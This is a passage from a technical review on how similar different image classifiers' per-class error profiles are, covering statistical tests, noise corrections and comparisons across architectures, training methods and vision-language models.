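For example, suppose three models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and their dominance probabilities are all zero. The images then fall into layers. All three models get the easiest 60% right, the two better models get another 10% right, and only the best model gets a further 10% right. The layers will have different sizes on a new test set. If the first layer shrinks to 50% and the other two become 12% and 9%, the accuracies will be 50%, 62% and 71%. A straight line between the weakest and the best model would predict 60.5% for the middle one, only 1.5 points below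 its actual accuracy.

The line fits because the second and third layers changed by similar factors. If they had become 40% and 0%, the accuracies would be 50%, 90% and 90%, and the line would miss by 20 points. Dominance alone is therefore not enough, and Mania and Sra also required the two test sets to be close. For any three models, they looked at each group of images that some of the models classify correctly and others do not. If such a group makes up a share *p* of the old test set, its share of the new one must lie between (1 − δ₁)p and (1 + δ₂)p, apart from a small allowance. Without that allowance, the middle model can be no further from the line than

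(δ₁ + δ₂) / 2 × 2g₁g₂ / (g₁ + g₂)

where g₁ and g₂ are the accuracy gaps between neighbouring models on the old test set. Small gaps and small changes between test sets both keep the models near the line.

For ImageNet and its new test set, they measured δ₁ = 0.31 and δ₂ = 0.38. Models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% could then miss the line by at most 5.5 points, including the allowance. They then constructed three models with the same accuracies but independent errors. Under the same limits on how the test set could change, their accuracies became 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, and the middle model fell 16.3 points below the line through the other two.

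Real models have dominance probabilities that are small but not zero. Mania and Sra allowed values up to 0.05 and found by numerical search that some line would come within 4.2 points of all three models. They had excluded one of the original 67 models because it made the two test sets look much less alike, although it did not violate the dominance assumption.

They suspected that CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, might be an exception, since it did better on the new ImageNet images than the linear trend predicted. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, using CLIP without any training on ImageNet and a residual network trained on a very large Google dataset and then partly trained on ImageNet. Both were above the line and had higher dominance probabilities than any of the standard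 models. The dominance assumption therefore failed, while the closeness condition still held. Once the residual network had finished training on ImageNet, its dominance probabilities were like those of the standard models and it had lost most of its extra robustness.

The explanation is incomplete, because a version of CLIP trained further on ImageNet returned to the line but kept somewhat high dominance probabilities. Low dominance and closeness are together sufficient for a linear trend, but not necessary.

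Andreassen and colleagues also looked at the 4.8% of ImageNet images that every standard model misclassified. The partly trained residual network got 237 of them right. Those 237 images came from 198 classes, with no more than three in any class, so the network's advantage would be hard to notice in a class profile.

### Wide and deep networks

Comparing two trained networks can't show whether an architecture favours certain classes, because another training run might give a different result. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, dealt with this by training 100 deep and 100 wide networks on ImageNet, each from different random starting weights. Both designs were versions of ResNet-50 that changed only the third of its four stages. In that stage, the deep version had 17 blocks of layers instead of 6, and the wide version had layers 2.8 times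 as wide. The deep networks averaged 78.00% accuracy and the wide ones 77.97%.

Comparing 50 networks of each kind, they found statistically significant differences on 419 of the 1,000 classes. Three of the five classes that most favoured width were scenes: "seashore", "library" and "bookshop". ImageNet's classes belong to a hierarchy of categories, so the researchers could also test whole groups:

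| Group | Classes | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structures and geological formations | 68 | 74.9% | 74.6% |
| Consumer goods | 62 | 72.1% | 72.4% |
| Dogs | 118 | 81.6% | 81.6% |

The first two differences are very unlikely to be due to chance variation between training runs (p = 0.00006 and p = 0.001), but they are tiny. The consumer goods group has 3,100 validation images, so a difference of 0.3 percentage points is about nine images per network. Only 11% of the variance in how the two designs differed on individual images was between classes. The rest was within classes, where neither a profile nor a dominance count can detect it.

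### Testing a win

A researcher may want to test the whole count or the result on one class. The usual test for the whole count is the sign test, which assumes that two equally good models are equally likely to win each class. According to *Oblique and rotation double random forest*, a model needs at least N/2 + 1.96 × √N / 2 wins out of N for significance at the 5% level, which is 9 out of 10 or 531 out of 1,000. VGG16's 9 wins over ResNet50 are therefore significant, but its 7 over MobileNet_V2 are not. The test also assumes that the classes are independent, which is doubtful when a network that favours the label "cat" gains accuracy on cats and loses it on dogs.

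The exact McNemar test is the standard way to compare two trained models on a single class. It uses only the images that exactly one model gets right. If the models are equally good, each should be right on about half of these, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. Kornblith, Shlens and Le point out in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) that such a test compares two trained models, not their architectures.

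Class accuracies alone may not be enough for this test. MobileNet_V2 misses 156 dogs and VGG16 misses 97, and that difference is significant however much their errors overlap. On birds, VGG16 misses 77 and MobileNet_V2 misses 60. If they share no errors, the split is 77 to 60 and the p-value is about 0.17. If MobileNet_V2's errors are all among VGG16's, the split is 17 to 0 and the p-value is about 0.00002.

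To compare architectures, researchers need repeated training runs. Nguyen and colleagues used Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two groups' mean accuracies by its standard error:

t = (x̄ − ȳ) / √(s₁²/m₁ + s₂²/m₂)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the mean accuracies on the class, s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations between runs, and m₁ and m₂ the numbers of runs. More runs make the test more sensitive but do not add test images, so a significant result shows only that the designs differ on the 50 images used. The result might differ on other images of the class.

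Testing 1,000 classes at the 5% level would produce about 50 significant results even if no class differed. Nguyen and colleagues found 419, far more than that. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) used the same test to find which ImageNet classes suffer or benefit when a network is compressed, with 30 training runs for each setting. They first subtracted each network's overall accuracy, so a uniform loss on all classes would not count. Setting 90% of the weights to zero produced 637 significant classes, and setting 30% to zero produced 68. Storing the weights at lower precision, in 16 bits, produced 58, barely more than chance would give.

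The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of 1,000 classes needs a p-value below 0.00005. Holm's less strict version compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/1,000, the next with 0.05/999 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Both limit the chance of even one false win. If a few false wins are acceptable, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits their expected share of the reported wins. Nguyen and colleagues used a method closely related to Holm's when they searched the hierarchy for groups that differed. They then measured the differences again on networks not used in the search, which guards against selecting groups that differed only by chance.

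When classes are small, a test corrected for multiple comparisons can detect only large differences in accuracy. With 50 images per class, one model is significantly better on a single McNemar test at the 5% level only if it is right on at least 6 images that the other gets wrong, even when the reverse never happens. With Bonferroni's correction for 1,000 classes, the minimum rises to 16 images, a lead of 32 percentage points.

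## How noise and shared test images distort the scores

Small test sets make it hard to tell which model is better on a single ImageNet class, and they also distort the similarity score for two models' error profiles. Chance errors lower the score when they differ between the models and can raise it when both models share them.

### The standard error of a class accuracy

Suppose a model would correctly classify a share *p* of all the images that could have represented a class. The test set contains only *n* of them. Count each image as 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if not. A single image then has a variance of p(1 − p), and the mean of *n* independent images has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of this:

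SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

| Test set | Images per class | Class accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (validation set) | 50 | 75% | 6.1 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 75% | 4.3 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 92% | 0.9 points |

About a third of the time, the measured accuracy is more than one standard error from the true one. An ImageNet class with a true accuracy of 75% could therefore easily be measured at 68% or 82%.

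### How independent noise lowers the correlation

Let σ² be the variance of a model's true accuracies across classes, and let *v* be the average variance of the noise. The measured accuracies then have a variance of about σ² + v. The share of this that reflects real differences between classes is the profile's reliability:

R = σ² / (σ² + v)

If two models' noise is independent, it makes both profiles more spread out but adds nothing, on average, to the products in the numerator of the correlation. The expected correlation is therefore

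r = ρ × √(R₁R₂)

where ρ is the correlation between the true profiles and R₁ and R₂ are the two reliabilities. This effect is called attenuation, and Spearman described it in 1904. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, point out that such a bias does not cancel out as the sample grows. For class profiles, the sample is the set of classes, so adding classes does not help. Adding images to each class does.

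Two hypothetical models have identical true profiles, with a mean accuracy of 75% and a standard deviation of 0.15 between classes. With 50 images per class, the average noise variance is (0.75 × 0.25 − 0.15²) / 50, or 0.0033. The reliability of each measured profile is therefore 0.0225 / 0.0258 = 0.87. If the noise is independent, the two measured profiles will correlate at about 0.87 instead of 1.

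If the standard deviation between classes is 0.20 and the noise stays the same, the expected correlation rises to 0.04 / 0.0433, or about 0.92. The classifiers have identical true profiles in both cases, so the higher score reflects only the wider spread. This is one possible reason for the higher similarity that Benz and colleagues found among adversarially trained ImageNet networks, which usually have a wider spread between classes.

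On CIFAR-10 the effect is much smaller. In Bennett and Min's table, VGG16's error rates have a variance of 14.8 squared percentage points across classes, of which sampling noise accounts for about 0.59. VGG16's reliability is therefore 0.96, and MobileNet_V2's is 0.95. Correcting the two networks' profile similarity of 0.755 for independent noise raises it only to 0.79, so the choice of test images explains little of the difference between them.

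For VGG16 and ResNet50, the same correction raises the correlation from 0.971 to 1.01, which is impossible for a true correlation. Saccenti and colleagues note that corrected correlations can exceed 1 because the correction also magnifies sampling error. With only ten classes, that error is large. The correction also assumes that the two networks' noise is independent, which is not true here.

### How shared images raise it

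Researchers almost always test both models on the same images. If the 50 photographs of a class happen to include more blurred or cluttered ones than usual, both models will score lower on that class than they should, and if the photographs are unusually clear, both will score higher. This chance variation makes the two profiles rise and fall together even if the models' true strengths are unrelated.

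Suppose that two models have the same spread and the same amount of noise, and that their noise has a correlation of *s*. The formula that Saccenti and colleagues give for positively correlated errors then reduces to

r = R × ρ + (1 − R) × s

The expected score is a weighted average of the true correlation, ρ, and the noise correlation, *s*. It is too low when ρ is greater than *s* and too high when ρ is less than *s*.

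The size of *s* depends on how much the models agree about which images are hard. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) provides data for estimating it. Jordan trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the images. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points between runs. For a test set of 10,000 images, the standard error formula gives 0.23 points. The ratio of the squares of these two figures implies that only about 42% of the sampling variance changes from run to run. The other 58% comes from the choice of images and is the same for every run.

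Jordan also explains theoretically why the split is close to half and half. His explanation relies on class-wise calibration: of the images that, say, 30% of training runs label "cat", about 30% are cats. He proved that, for a task with two classes, this property makes the variance between runs approximately the error rate divided by 2n. For an accurate network, that is about half the variance in the standard error formula. He tested the prediction on 511 two-class tasks, made by dividing the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in every possible way, and it fitted closely (R² = 0.996).

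Different architectures seem to share about as much of the noise. Mania and Sra cited agreement between ImageNet models that was about 0.25 higher than it would be if the models' errors were independent. For two models with accuracies of 70% and 76%, this implies a correlation of about 0.64 between their errors, and roughly 0.6 within classes.

With *s* set to 0.6 and the noise variance still at 0.0033, the expected scores are:

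| True spread between classes | Identical profiles, separate images | Identical profiles, same images | Unrelated profiles, separate images | Unrelated profiles, same images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.05 |

When classes differ widely in difficulty, shared test images cannot produce a high score on their own. They matter much more when a model is almost equally accurate on every class, because most of the variation in its per-class error profile is then noise.

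### Scoring the two models on different images

To correct for shared luck, we can randomly split each class's images into two halves and score model A on one half and model B on the other. Unusually hard images in A's half then don't affect B's score.

The cost is more attenuation, because each half has only 25 images per ImageNet class. In the hypothetical case with a spread of 0.15, the noise variance doubles to 0.0066 and two identical profiles correlate at only 0.77. But the same halves can be used to estimate the reliability. The researcher scores model A on both halves and correlates the two resulting profiles, then does the same for model B. The estimate of the true correlation is

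ρ = r(A₁, B₂) / √(r(A₁, A₂) × r(B₁, B₂))

where A₁ is model A's profile on the first half, B₂ is model B's on the second, and so on. If r(A₁, B₂) is 0.70 and the two reliabilities are 0.78 and 0.76, the estimate is 0.91. Since it depends on how the images happen to fall into halves, it is best to repeat the split many times and average the results.

Neuroscientists use a similar correction. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* compares monkeys' accuracy on individual images with what a decoder can read from their neurons. It divides the correlation by the geometric mean of the two reliabilities and repeats the calculation with 20 splits. It also applies the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), which converts the reliability of half the data into the reliability of all of it. In the hypothetical case, the formula converts 0.77 back to 0.87.

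That study splits repeated presentations of each image. Class profiles need more care, because the noise comes partly from the images themselves. Dividing a correlation computed on the full, shared test set by the reliability would give two identical profiles a score of 0.95 / 0.87, or about 1.09. The correlation, like the reliability, has to be computed between separate sets of images.

### Two baselines

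Even a corrected score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Two useful baselines are the score for two training runs of the same architecture and the score after shuffling the class labels.

The first baseline shows how similar two profiles can be when the architecture is the same. Suppose two different architectures have a profile similarity of 0.94 on ImageNet. If two seeds of one architecture score about 0.95 on the same images, changing the architecture made almost no difference, but if they score 0.99, it made some.

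A classifier's per-class accuracies vary more between training runs than its overall accuracy does. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained an 18-layer residual network ten times on each of the CIFAR datasets. The standard deviation of class accuracy was up to 4 times that of overall accuracy on CIFAR-10, and up to 23 times on CIFAR-100. Much of this is because each class has fewer test images than the full test set. A CIFAR-10 class has a tenth of the images, which alone would make its accuracy vary about 3.2 times as much (√10). A CIFAR-100 class has a hundredth, so the factor is 10. The figure of 23 is also probably inflated, because it is the largest of 100 noisy estimates. But some of the excess may be real, if one class tends to gain accuracy in the runs where a similar class loses it.

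*Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2020) reports a more extreme case. In one set of 16 runs of the same network on CIFAR-100, overall accuracy ranged from 78.2% to 81.0%, while accuracy on the class "bee" ranged from 22.7% to 72.7%. The test set had only 22 bees, so the gap was 11 images. In another set of 16 runs, all with identical random seeds, accuracy on "camel" still ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%. Runs with identical seeds can differ because graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny rounding differences grow during training.

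These runs were chosen for having the largest differences, and a run that scores well by luck is usually not a better network. Jordan split the CIFAR-10 test images into two halves and found that the quarter of his runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second. He estimated that true overall accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.033 points across runs. True per-class accuracies could still vary more, because a gain on cats can offset a loss on dogs.

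Jordan's result also depends on training the networks to completion. After 4 passes through the training images instead of 64, the networks differed substantially in true accuracy. Benz and colleagues similarly found that class profiles fluctuated strongly early in training and became more stable once the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) was lower.

The baseline should also use the same kind of score as the main comparison. Some researchers compare robustness profiles instead of ordinary accuracy, and robustness can vary far more between seeds. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds for certified robustness, which requires a proof that no small change to an image will alter the prediction. The paper contrasts this with the 0.1% standard deviation Picard found in 2021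 for accuracy on ImageNet.

Nguyen and colleagues compared 100 wide networks with 100 deep ones on CIFAR-10. To see how much difference random seeds alone make, they also compared two separate groups of 100 deep networks. The wide and deep networks had almost the same average accuracy (94.08% and 94.09%), but their accuracies on individual images differed much more than those of the two deep groups. The researchers also compared class accuracies on ImageNet in the same way, with groups of 50.

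Benz and colleagues did not report a comparison between two seeds in their 2020 study. In their closest test, they changed the optimiser, the learning rate schedule or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) on CIFAR-10, and all the cosines stayed above 0.97. Each setting needed its own training run, so these scores probably reflect some variation between runs as well as the change in settings. They suggest that two seeds of that network would also score high, but they do not show how much seeds vary on the other datasets.

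The second baseline shows what score to expect if two models had nothing in common. The researcher randomly shuffles one profile's entries across the classes, recalculates the score against the other profile, and repeats this thousands of times. The shuffled correlations average zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√(k − 1) for *k* classes. That is 0.33 for ten classes, 0.10 for 100 and 0.03 for 1,000. If the score of 0.64 that Benz and colleagues reported on MNIST is a correlation, it is less than two standard deviations above zero. The same score on ImageNet would be about 20 standard deviations above zero.

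Shuffling is especially helpful for cosines of uncentred profiles, which can be high even when the profiles are unrelated. But a score can exceed the shuffled baseline even when two models agree very little about which classes are hard. On ImageNet, for example, a correlation of 0.10 would be well above it.

### A chi-squared test that does not match its data

In *Causal Explanations of Image Misclassifications*, Bennett and Min used a chi-squared test to check whether their six CIFAR-10 networks had different error rates on each class. The test compares each observed count with the count expected if the networks did not differ:

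χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

They reported a p-value close to 1 and concluded that the class error rates were homogeneous across architectures. Their own table contradicts this.

The dog class alone shows the problem. Out of 1,000 dogs, the six networks misclassified 97, 100, 104, 143, 156 and 129. The average is 121.5, and the squared differences from it sum to 3,077.5. Dividing that sum by 121.5 gives 25.3 for the misclassified dogs, and dividing it by 878.5 gives 3.5 for the correctly classified ones. The total is 28.8 on 5 degrees of freedom, with a p-value of about 0.00003. A test of whether the six networks distribute their errors across the ten classes in the same way gives 113 on 45 degrees of freedom, with a p-value below 0.000001.

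The most likely explanation is that they ran the test on error rates instead of counts, though they did not say which numbers they used. Replacing counts with rates, such as 97 dogs with 0.097, divides every term by 1,000, so the statistic for the whole table falls from 113 to 0.11 and the p-value becomes almost 1. A statistic that low should have been a warning, because it would average about 45 if the networks had the same underlying error distribution and were tested on independent images.

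The test on counts assumes that each network was evaluated on a different sample of images, but all six were evaluated on the same ones. This probably makes the test too cautious, because an unusually hard set of dogs raises all six error counts together, and that shared increase largely cancels out when the networks are compared. With results for individual images, Cochran's Q test, which extends McNemar's test to more than two models, would account for the shared images.

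Networks can have similar error profiles even when the chi-squared test rejects homogeneity, the hypothesis that their profiles are the same. With enough images, the test can detect tiny differences. Profile similarity measures how closely the profiles agree, and for these networks it ranges from 0.65 to 0.97.

The result also does not show that the architectures differ. Bennett and Min describe only one training run per network, so a difference could come from the architecture or from the seed. The largest gap on dogs, between VGG16 and MobileNet_V2, is 5.9 percentage points. In the runs by Zhuang and colleagues, the standard deviation of the score for a CIFAR-10 class was at most about 0.7 points, which would make the gap about six times the standard deviation of a difference between two runs. In CIFAR-10 runs without fixed seeds, Pham and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 2.8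 points for two other residual networks, with a quarter as many test images per class. With a standard deviation of 2.8 points, the gap would be only about one and a half times the standard deviation of a difference, and a second run of each network could plausibly close it.

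## How alike the profiles of different architectures are

Benz and colleagues published the widest set of profile similarities for different architectures. They planned to compare LeNet, a small network from 1998, and four families of deeper convolutional networks: VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and Inception. On ImageNet they also compared Wide-ResNet and ResNeXt, two variants of ResNet.

| Test set | Classes | Profile similarity |
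|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0.64 (one pair) |
| SVHN | 10 | about 0.84 on average |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | above 0.93 for every pair |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | above 0.83 for every pair |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | above 0.88 for every pair, at most 0.95 |

The MNIST pair was LeNet and another small network, and LeNet's accuracy varied more from digit to digit. The low score is weak evidence that the two networks differ, because a network with 99% accuracy misses only about ten test images of each digit, and the choice of test images alone would typically change that number by about three.

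Wide-ResNet and ResNeXt have the highest ImageNet score, 0.95. Two models with identical true profiles would also score about 0.95 on 50 images per class if their accuracies had a standard deviation of 15 points between classes. Class difficulty may therefore be almost identical for these two designs. They are also closely related, and every network in the comparison was convolutional.

The CIFAR-10 scores are harder to reconcile with other data. Bennett and Min's six networks come from many of the same families, but only two of their 15 pairs have a profile similarity above 0.93, and the average is 0.86. The lowest scores all involve MobileNet_V2, which Benz and colleagues did not plan to test, but the lowest score without it is still only 0.82.

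Chance differences between training runs could explain part of this, because a small shift between "cat" and "dog" changes the score a lot. Benz and colleagues may also have used error rates without centring them. Computed the same way, 14 of Bennett and Min's 15 pairs would also be above 0.93. For both reasons, the CIFAR-10 figure is less reliable than it appears.

### A network that sees only small patches

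BagNet-33 is a more demanding test of whether architecture matters, because each of its patches covers about 2% of a 224 by 224 image, while an ordinary network can combine information from the whole image.

Brendel and Bethge judged from scatter plots that its class errors were fairly consistent with those of ordinary networks, but they gave no correlation coefficient. A scatter plot of 1,000 points can look orderly at a correlation of either 0.7 or 0.95, so this result can't be ranked against the cosines above.

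The BagNet paper reports correlations between the logits (raw outputs) of BagNets and those of VGG-16, not between their accuracies on each class. The correlation was 0.70 with patches of 9 pixels, 0.79 with 17 and 0.88 with 33. A network's outputs can therefore come quite close to VGG-16's even when it has no information about how the parts of an object fit together.

### From small networks to kernel machines

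Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, compared a much wider range of models. They measured how hard it was to tell apart each of the 190 pairs of CIFAR-100's 20 superclasses. For each pair, they kept only the model's outputs for those two classes and calculated how often the higher output belonged to the correct class.

ResNet-18 separated "flowers" from "aquatic mammals" almost perfectly but did much worse on "insects" against "non-insect invertebrates". Bell and Sagun then repeated the experiment with:

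- a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that here used a kernel, a function that measures how similar two images are;
- fully connected networks with three and five layers, which have no built-in knowledge of image structure;
- LeNet, AlexNet, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50;
- simple classifiers trained on the features of two large pretrained networks, one of which had learned from a billion Instagram images without labels.

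They compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's τ. For every two class pairs, this measure records whether both models rank the same one as harder. The score is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements, so it runs from −1 to 1. With 190 class pairs, there are 17,955 such comparisons.

Every τ was positive. It was high between the three-layer network and LeNet, and much lower between the support vector machine and the network pretrained on Instagram images. Bell and Sagun concluded that some of the difficulty comes from the data and a substantial part from the model.

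Bell and Sagun's scores are not directly comparable with the cosines, because τ is usually smaller than a correlation for the same data. If two sets of accuracies followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, τ would be only about 0.71. The models also differed greatly in accuracy. A strong model separates most pairs almost perfectly, so its ranking of them can depend on a few images, which probably lowers its agreement with weaker models. But they trained each model on ten random splits of the data, so a single lucky test set can't explain the pattern.

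They also tried to predict the difficulty of a class pair without any model, using the distance between the average images of the two classes. This distance explained only about 6% of the variation in ResNet-18's results, and for some class pairs a greater distance went with lower accuracy. But it is a very crude measure of class overlap. Two breeds of dog photographed against different backgrounds could have very different average images and still be hard to tell apart. A better measure might predict much more.

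### Optimisers and training rules

Ordinary changes to the training procedure affect the profile less than changes of architecture do. Benz and colleagues got the cosines above 0.97 on CIFAR-10 by changing one training setting of a ResNet-18 at a time. They replaced stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting the weights, with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. In other runs, they cut the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.00001 or made the learning rate rise and fall in cycles.

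These changes are modest, since every version still learned by passing error signals back through the whole network. *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* (Yousefiramandi, 2026) studies a training method without that step, in which each block of layers learns from its own score. In one of its tables, "cat" was the hardest CIFAR-10 class for all seven variants, with accuracies between 74.5% and 80.2%. The variants differ in how they train and are not seven unrelated architectures, but the result suggests that the difficulty of cats does not depend on the usual way of training.

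The test images can affect a profile more than the optimiser does. When Benz and colleagues tested a ResNet-56 on artificially degraded CIFAR-10 images, dogs replaced cats as the weakest class for most kinds of degradation. Random noise reduced overall accuracy from 93.7% to 41.6%, but accuracy on frogs was strikingly high because the network also labelled many other images "frog". A profile therefore describes a model on a particular kind of image, and two models with the same profile on clean photographs might have different profiles on foggy ones.

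### Adversarially trained networks

On ImageNet, Benz and colleagues also compared five adversarially trained networks. The attack used in training could change an image by a distance of up to 3, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Every pair had a profile similarity above 0.92, compared with 0.88 for ordinary networks. The adversarially trained networks also had a wider spread between classes, which by itself makes the scores less sensitive to noise.

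Another weakness of the comparison between 0.92 and 0.88 is that each figure is the lowest score in its group, so it depends on which networks the group contains. All five adversarially trained networks came from the same earlier study and used the same attack limit. A group of ordinary networks with more varied designs could have a lower minimum even if adversarial training had no effect on similarity.

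A ResNet-50 with ordinary training and one with adversarial training had similar per-class error profiles, though the adversarially trained model had larger gaps between classes. Adversarial training therefore seems to exaggerate the existing pattern more than it replaces it.

*Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) reports the accuracy of four adversarial training defences on each CIFAR-10 class under five attacks. These profiles measure robustness, since the models were classifying altered images. "Cat" was the weakest class and "automobile" the strongest in all 20 combinations of defence and attack.

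Under projected gradient descent, the standard attack that alters an image in many small steps, the defences had these accuracies in percent:

| Class | Madry | TRADES | MART | HE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 63.8 | 67.8 | 64.5 | 64.9 |
| Automobile | 71.6 | 80.6 | 78.0 | 79.3 |
| Bird | 39.1 | 37.8 | 45.1 | 41.0 |
| Cat | 25.3 | 29.4 | 35.4 | 34.5 |
| Deer | 36.7 | 40.6 | 37.7 | 47.9 |
| Dog | 38.6 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 51.5 |
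| Frog | 57.4 | 59.3 | 65.3 | 67.6 |
| Horse | 59.5 | 66.9 | 67.5 | 70.5 |
| Ship | 63.1 | 71.8 | 76.3 | 76.9 |
| Truck | 66.8 | 65.6 | 69.5 | 73.2 |

The profile similarities calculated from this table range from 0.96 to 0.98. Without cats, the scores are still between 0.94 and 0.97, so cats don't explain the agreement. The gaps between classes are so large that a few points of noise hardly affect the scores.

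The attack has a somewhat larger effect than the defence. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the altered images using a different model. Each defence's profile under this weaker attack correlates with its profile in the table at between 0.92 and 0.97.

### How profiles settle during training

A profile taken early in training can be misleading, because class accuracies are still fluctuating strongly. Differences between classes remain after the accuracies settle. In the MNIST runs by Benz and colleagues, the tenth class, presumably the digit 9, stayed the weakest late in training.

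Bell and Sagun followed the gap between an easy and a hard task more closely. They combined two pairs of CIFAR-100 classes into one binary classification task. The easy pair was "flowers" and "aquatic mammals", and the hard pair was "medium mammals" and "carnivores". ResNet-18 learned the easy images faster, and the gap in test accuracy peaked after a few steps, then narrowed slightly and levelled off. The gap remained even after the network classified all the training images correctly.

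When Tian and colleagues trained a network adversarially on ImageNet, the gap in robustness between the best and worst of 12 randomly chosen classes grew during training to about 80 percentage points. They attributed the growth to a three-stage training schedule. On MNIST, where overall robustness was above 95%, the largest gap was 6 points.

Networks that stopped training at different stages could have different profiles even if they have the same architecture. Researchers who compare downloaded models usually can't control for this.

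### Supervised and CLIP training

Convolutional networks and transformers can have similar weaknesses if they are trained in the same way. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2024) compared ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with a vision transformer of about the same size. It tested two versions of each, one trained on labelled images (supervised) and one trained to match images with their captions (CLIP).

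| Model | Training | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | Supervised | 85.5% |
| Vision transformer | Supervised | 85.5% |
| ConvNeXt | CLIP | 66.3% |
| Vision transformer | CLIP | 67.0% |

They did not compare class profiles. Instead, they used human annotations of 16 factors that can make an ImageNet photograph unusual, such as pose, darkness or an object that blocks the view. For each factor, they calculated

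error ratio = error rate on images with that factor / overall error rate

The two architectures had similar ratios on most factors when their training was the same. The supervised models differed from each other mainly on unusual styles and on images where a person blocked the object. The CLIP models differed from each other on style, darkness and images with several objects. Both CLIP models had lower ratios than the supervised ones, so the models differed more clearly by training than by architecture.

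Part of that separation may come from dividing by the overall error rate. Suppose a supervised model has an error rate of 14.5% overall and 29% on images with unusual textures, a ratio of 2. If another model's error rate were 18.5 points higher on every kind of image, its rates would be 33% and 47.5%, and its ratio would be only 1.44. Yet the two models' centred profiles would be identical. Because the CLIP models made more than twice as many errors overall, their lower ratios don't necessarily mean that they have different weaknesses.

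Correlations avoid this problem, and a later study provides the numbers to calculate them. For *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?*, Huang, Ojha and colleagues (2025) generated 36,000 images of 100 ImageNet categories. The images varied in ten attributes, including size, lighting, texture and the object's position, and had three levels of difficulty. The researchers tested supervised and CLIP-trained versions of a ResNet-101, a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt, and gave more points for harder images.

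From their table of scores, one can make a profile with ten attributes in place of classes. The average correlations between these profiles are:

| Pairs of models | All ten attributes | Without position |
|---|---|---|
| Different architectures, both supervised | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Different architectures, both CLIP | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Same architecture, supervised and CLIP | 0.61 | 0.63 |

With all ten attributes included, models that share a training method are more alike than models that share an architecture, as Vishniakov and colleagues also found. But the high similarity score for the CLIP models depends heavily on one attribute. All three scored 26 to 29 points above their own averages on images that varied the object's position. Without that attribute, they are no more alike than models with the same architecture and different training.

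The supervised models are also less alike than their average correlation suggests. ResNet-101 and the vision transformer correlate at 0.94, but ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt, both convolutional, correlate at only 0.62. Whether a network uses convolution is therefore not enough to predict which others it will resemble. There is still some agreement across the six models, since Huang and colleagues found that most of them struggled with size, texture, style and viewpoint.

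In both studies, the CLIP models also learned from different images than the other models did, so the comparisons cannot separate the effect of the captions from the effect of the images.

### Vision-language and self-supervised models

Nobody appears to have repeated the cosine study on current models. The closest work is *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), which reports rank correlations of class accuracies for 13 models. They relabelled the validation images of 625 ImageNet classes by hand, because many of the original labels were wrong or incomplete. For the class comparison, they used only the 18,071 images with a single correct label after relabelling. These images covered 665 classes, an average of about 27 per class, so the class accuracies are noisier than on the full validation set.

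The models formed three groups:

- The supervised networks were highly correlated with one another. They include both a convolutional family, EfficientNet, and a transformer, EVA-02.
- Models that match images with text, such as SigLIP, were strongly correlated with one another and moderately correlated with the supervised networks.
- Multimodal large language models, which take images as input and answer in words, were less similar to all the others.

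Kisel and colleagues describe these correlations in their text but give no coefficients there. The study's only closed model is GPT-4o, from 2024, so the comparison does not include the strongest multimodal models of late 2026.

DINOv3 is self-supervised, meaning it learns from images without labels, so the researchers had to add a way of choosing a class. One version used the labels of the 11 most similar ImageNet training images, and its profile grouped with those of the supervised models. Another version compared the image with the class names, and its profile grouped with those of the models that match images with text. The two versions also differed in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the class was chosen. But it suggests that a model's profile depends partly on whether the model has access to ImageNet's labels when it chooses a class.

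The researchers also scored the original ImageNet labels against the new labels, as if the original labels were another model's predictions. The resulting profile correlated strongly with those of the best supervised and self-supervised models, which tended to do badly on the classes where the original labels were least reliable. Networks trained on the same labels can have similar profiles partly because they have learned the same labelling mistakes.

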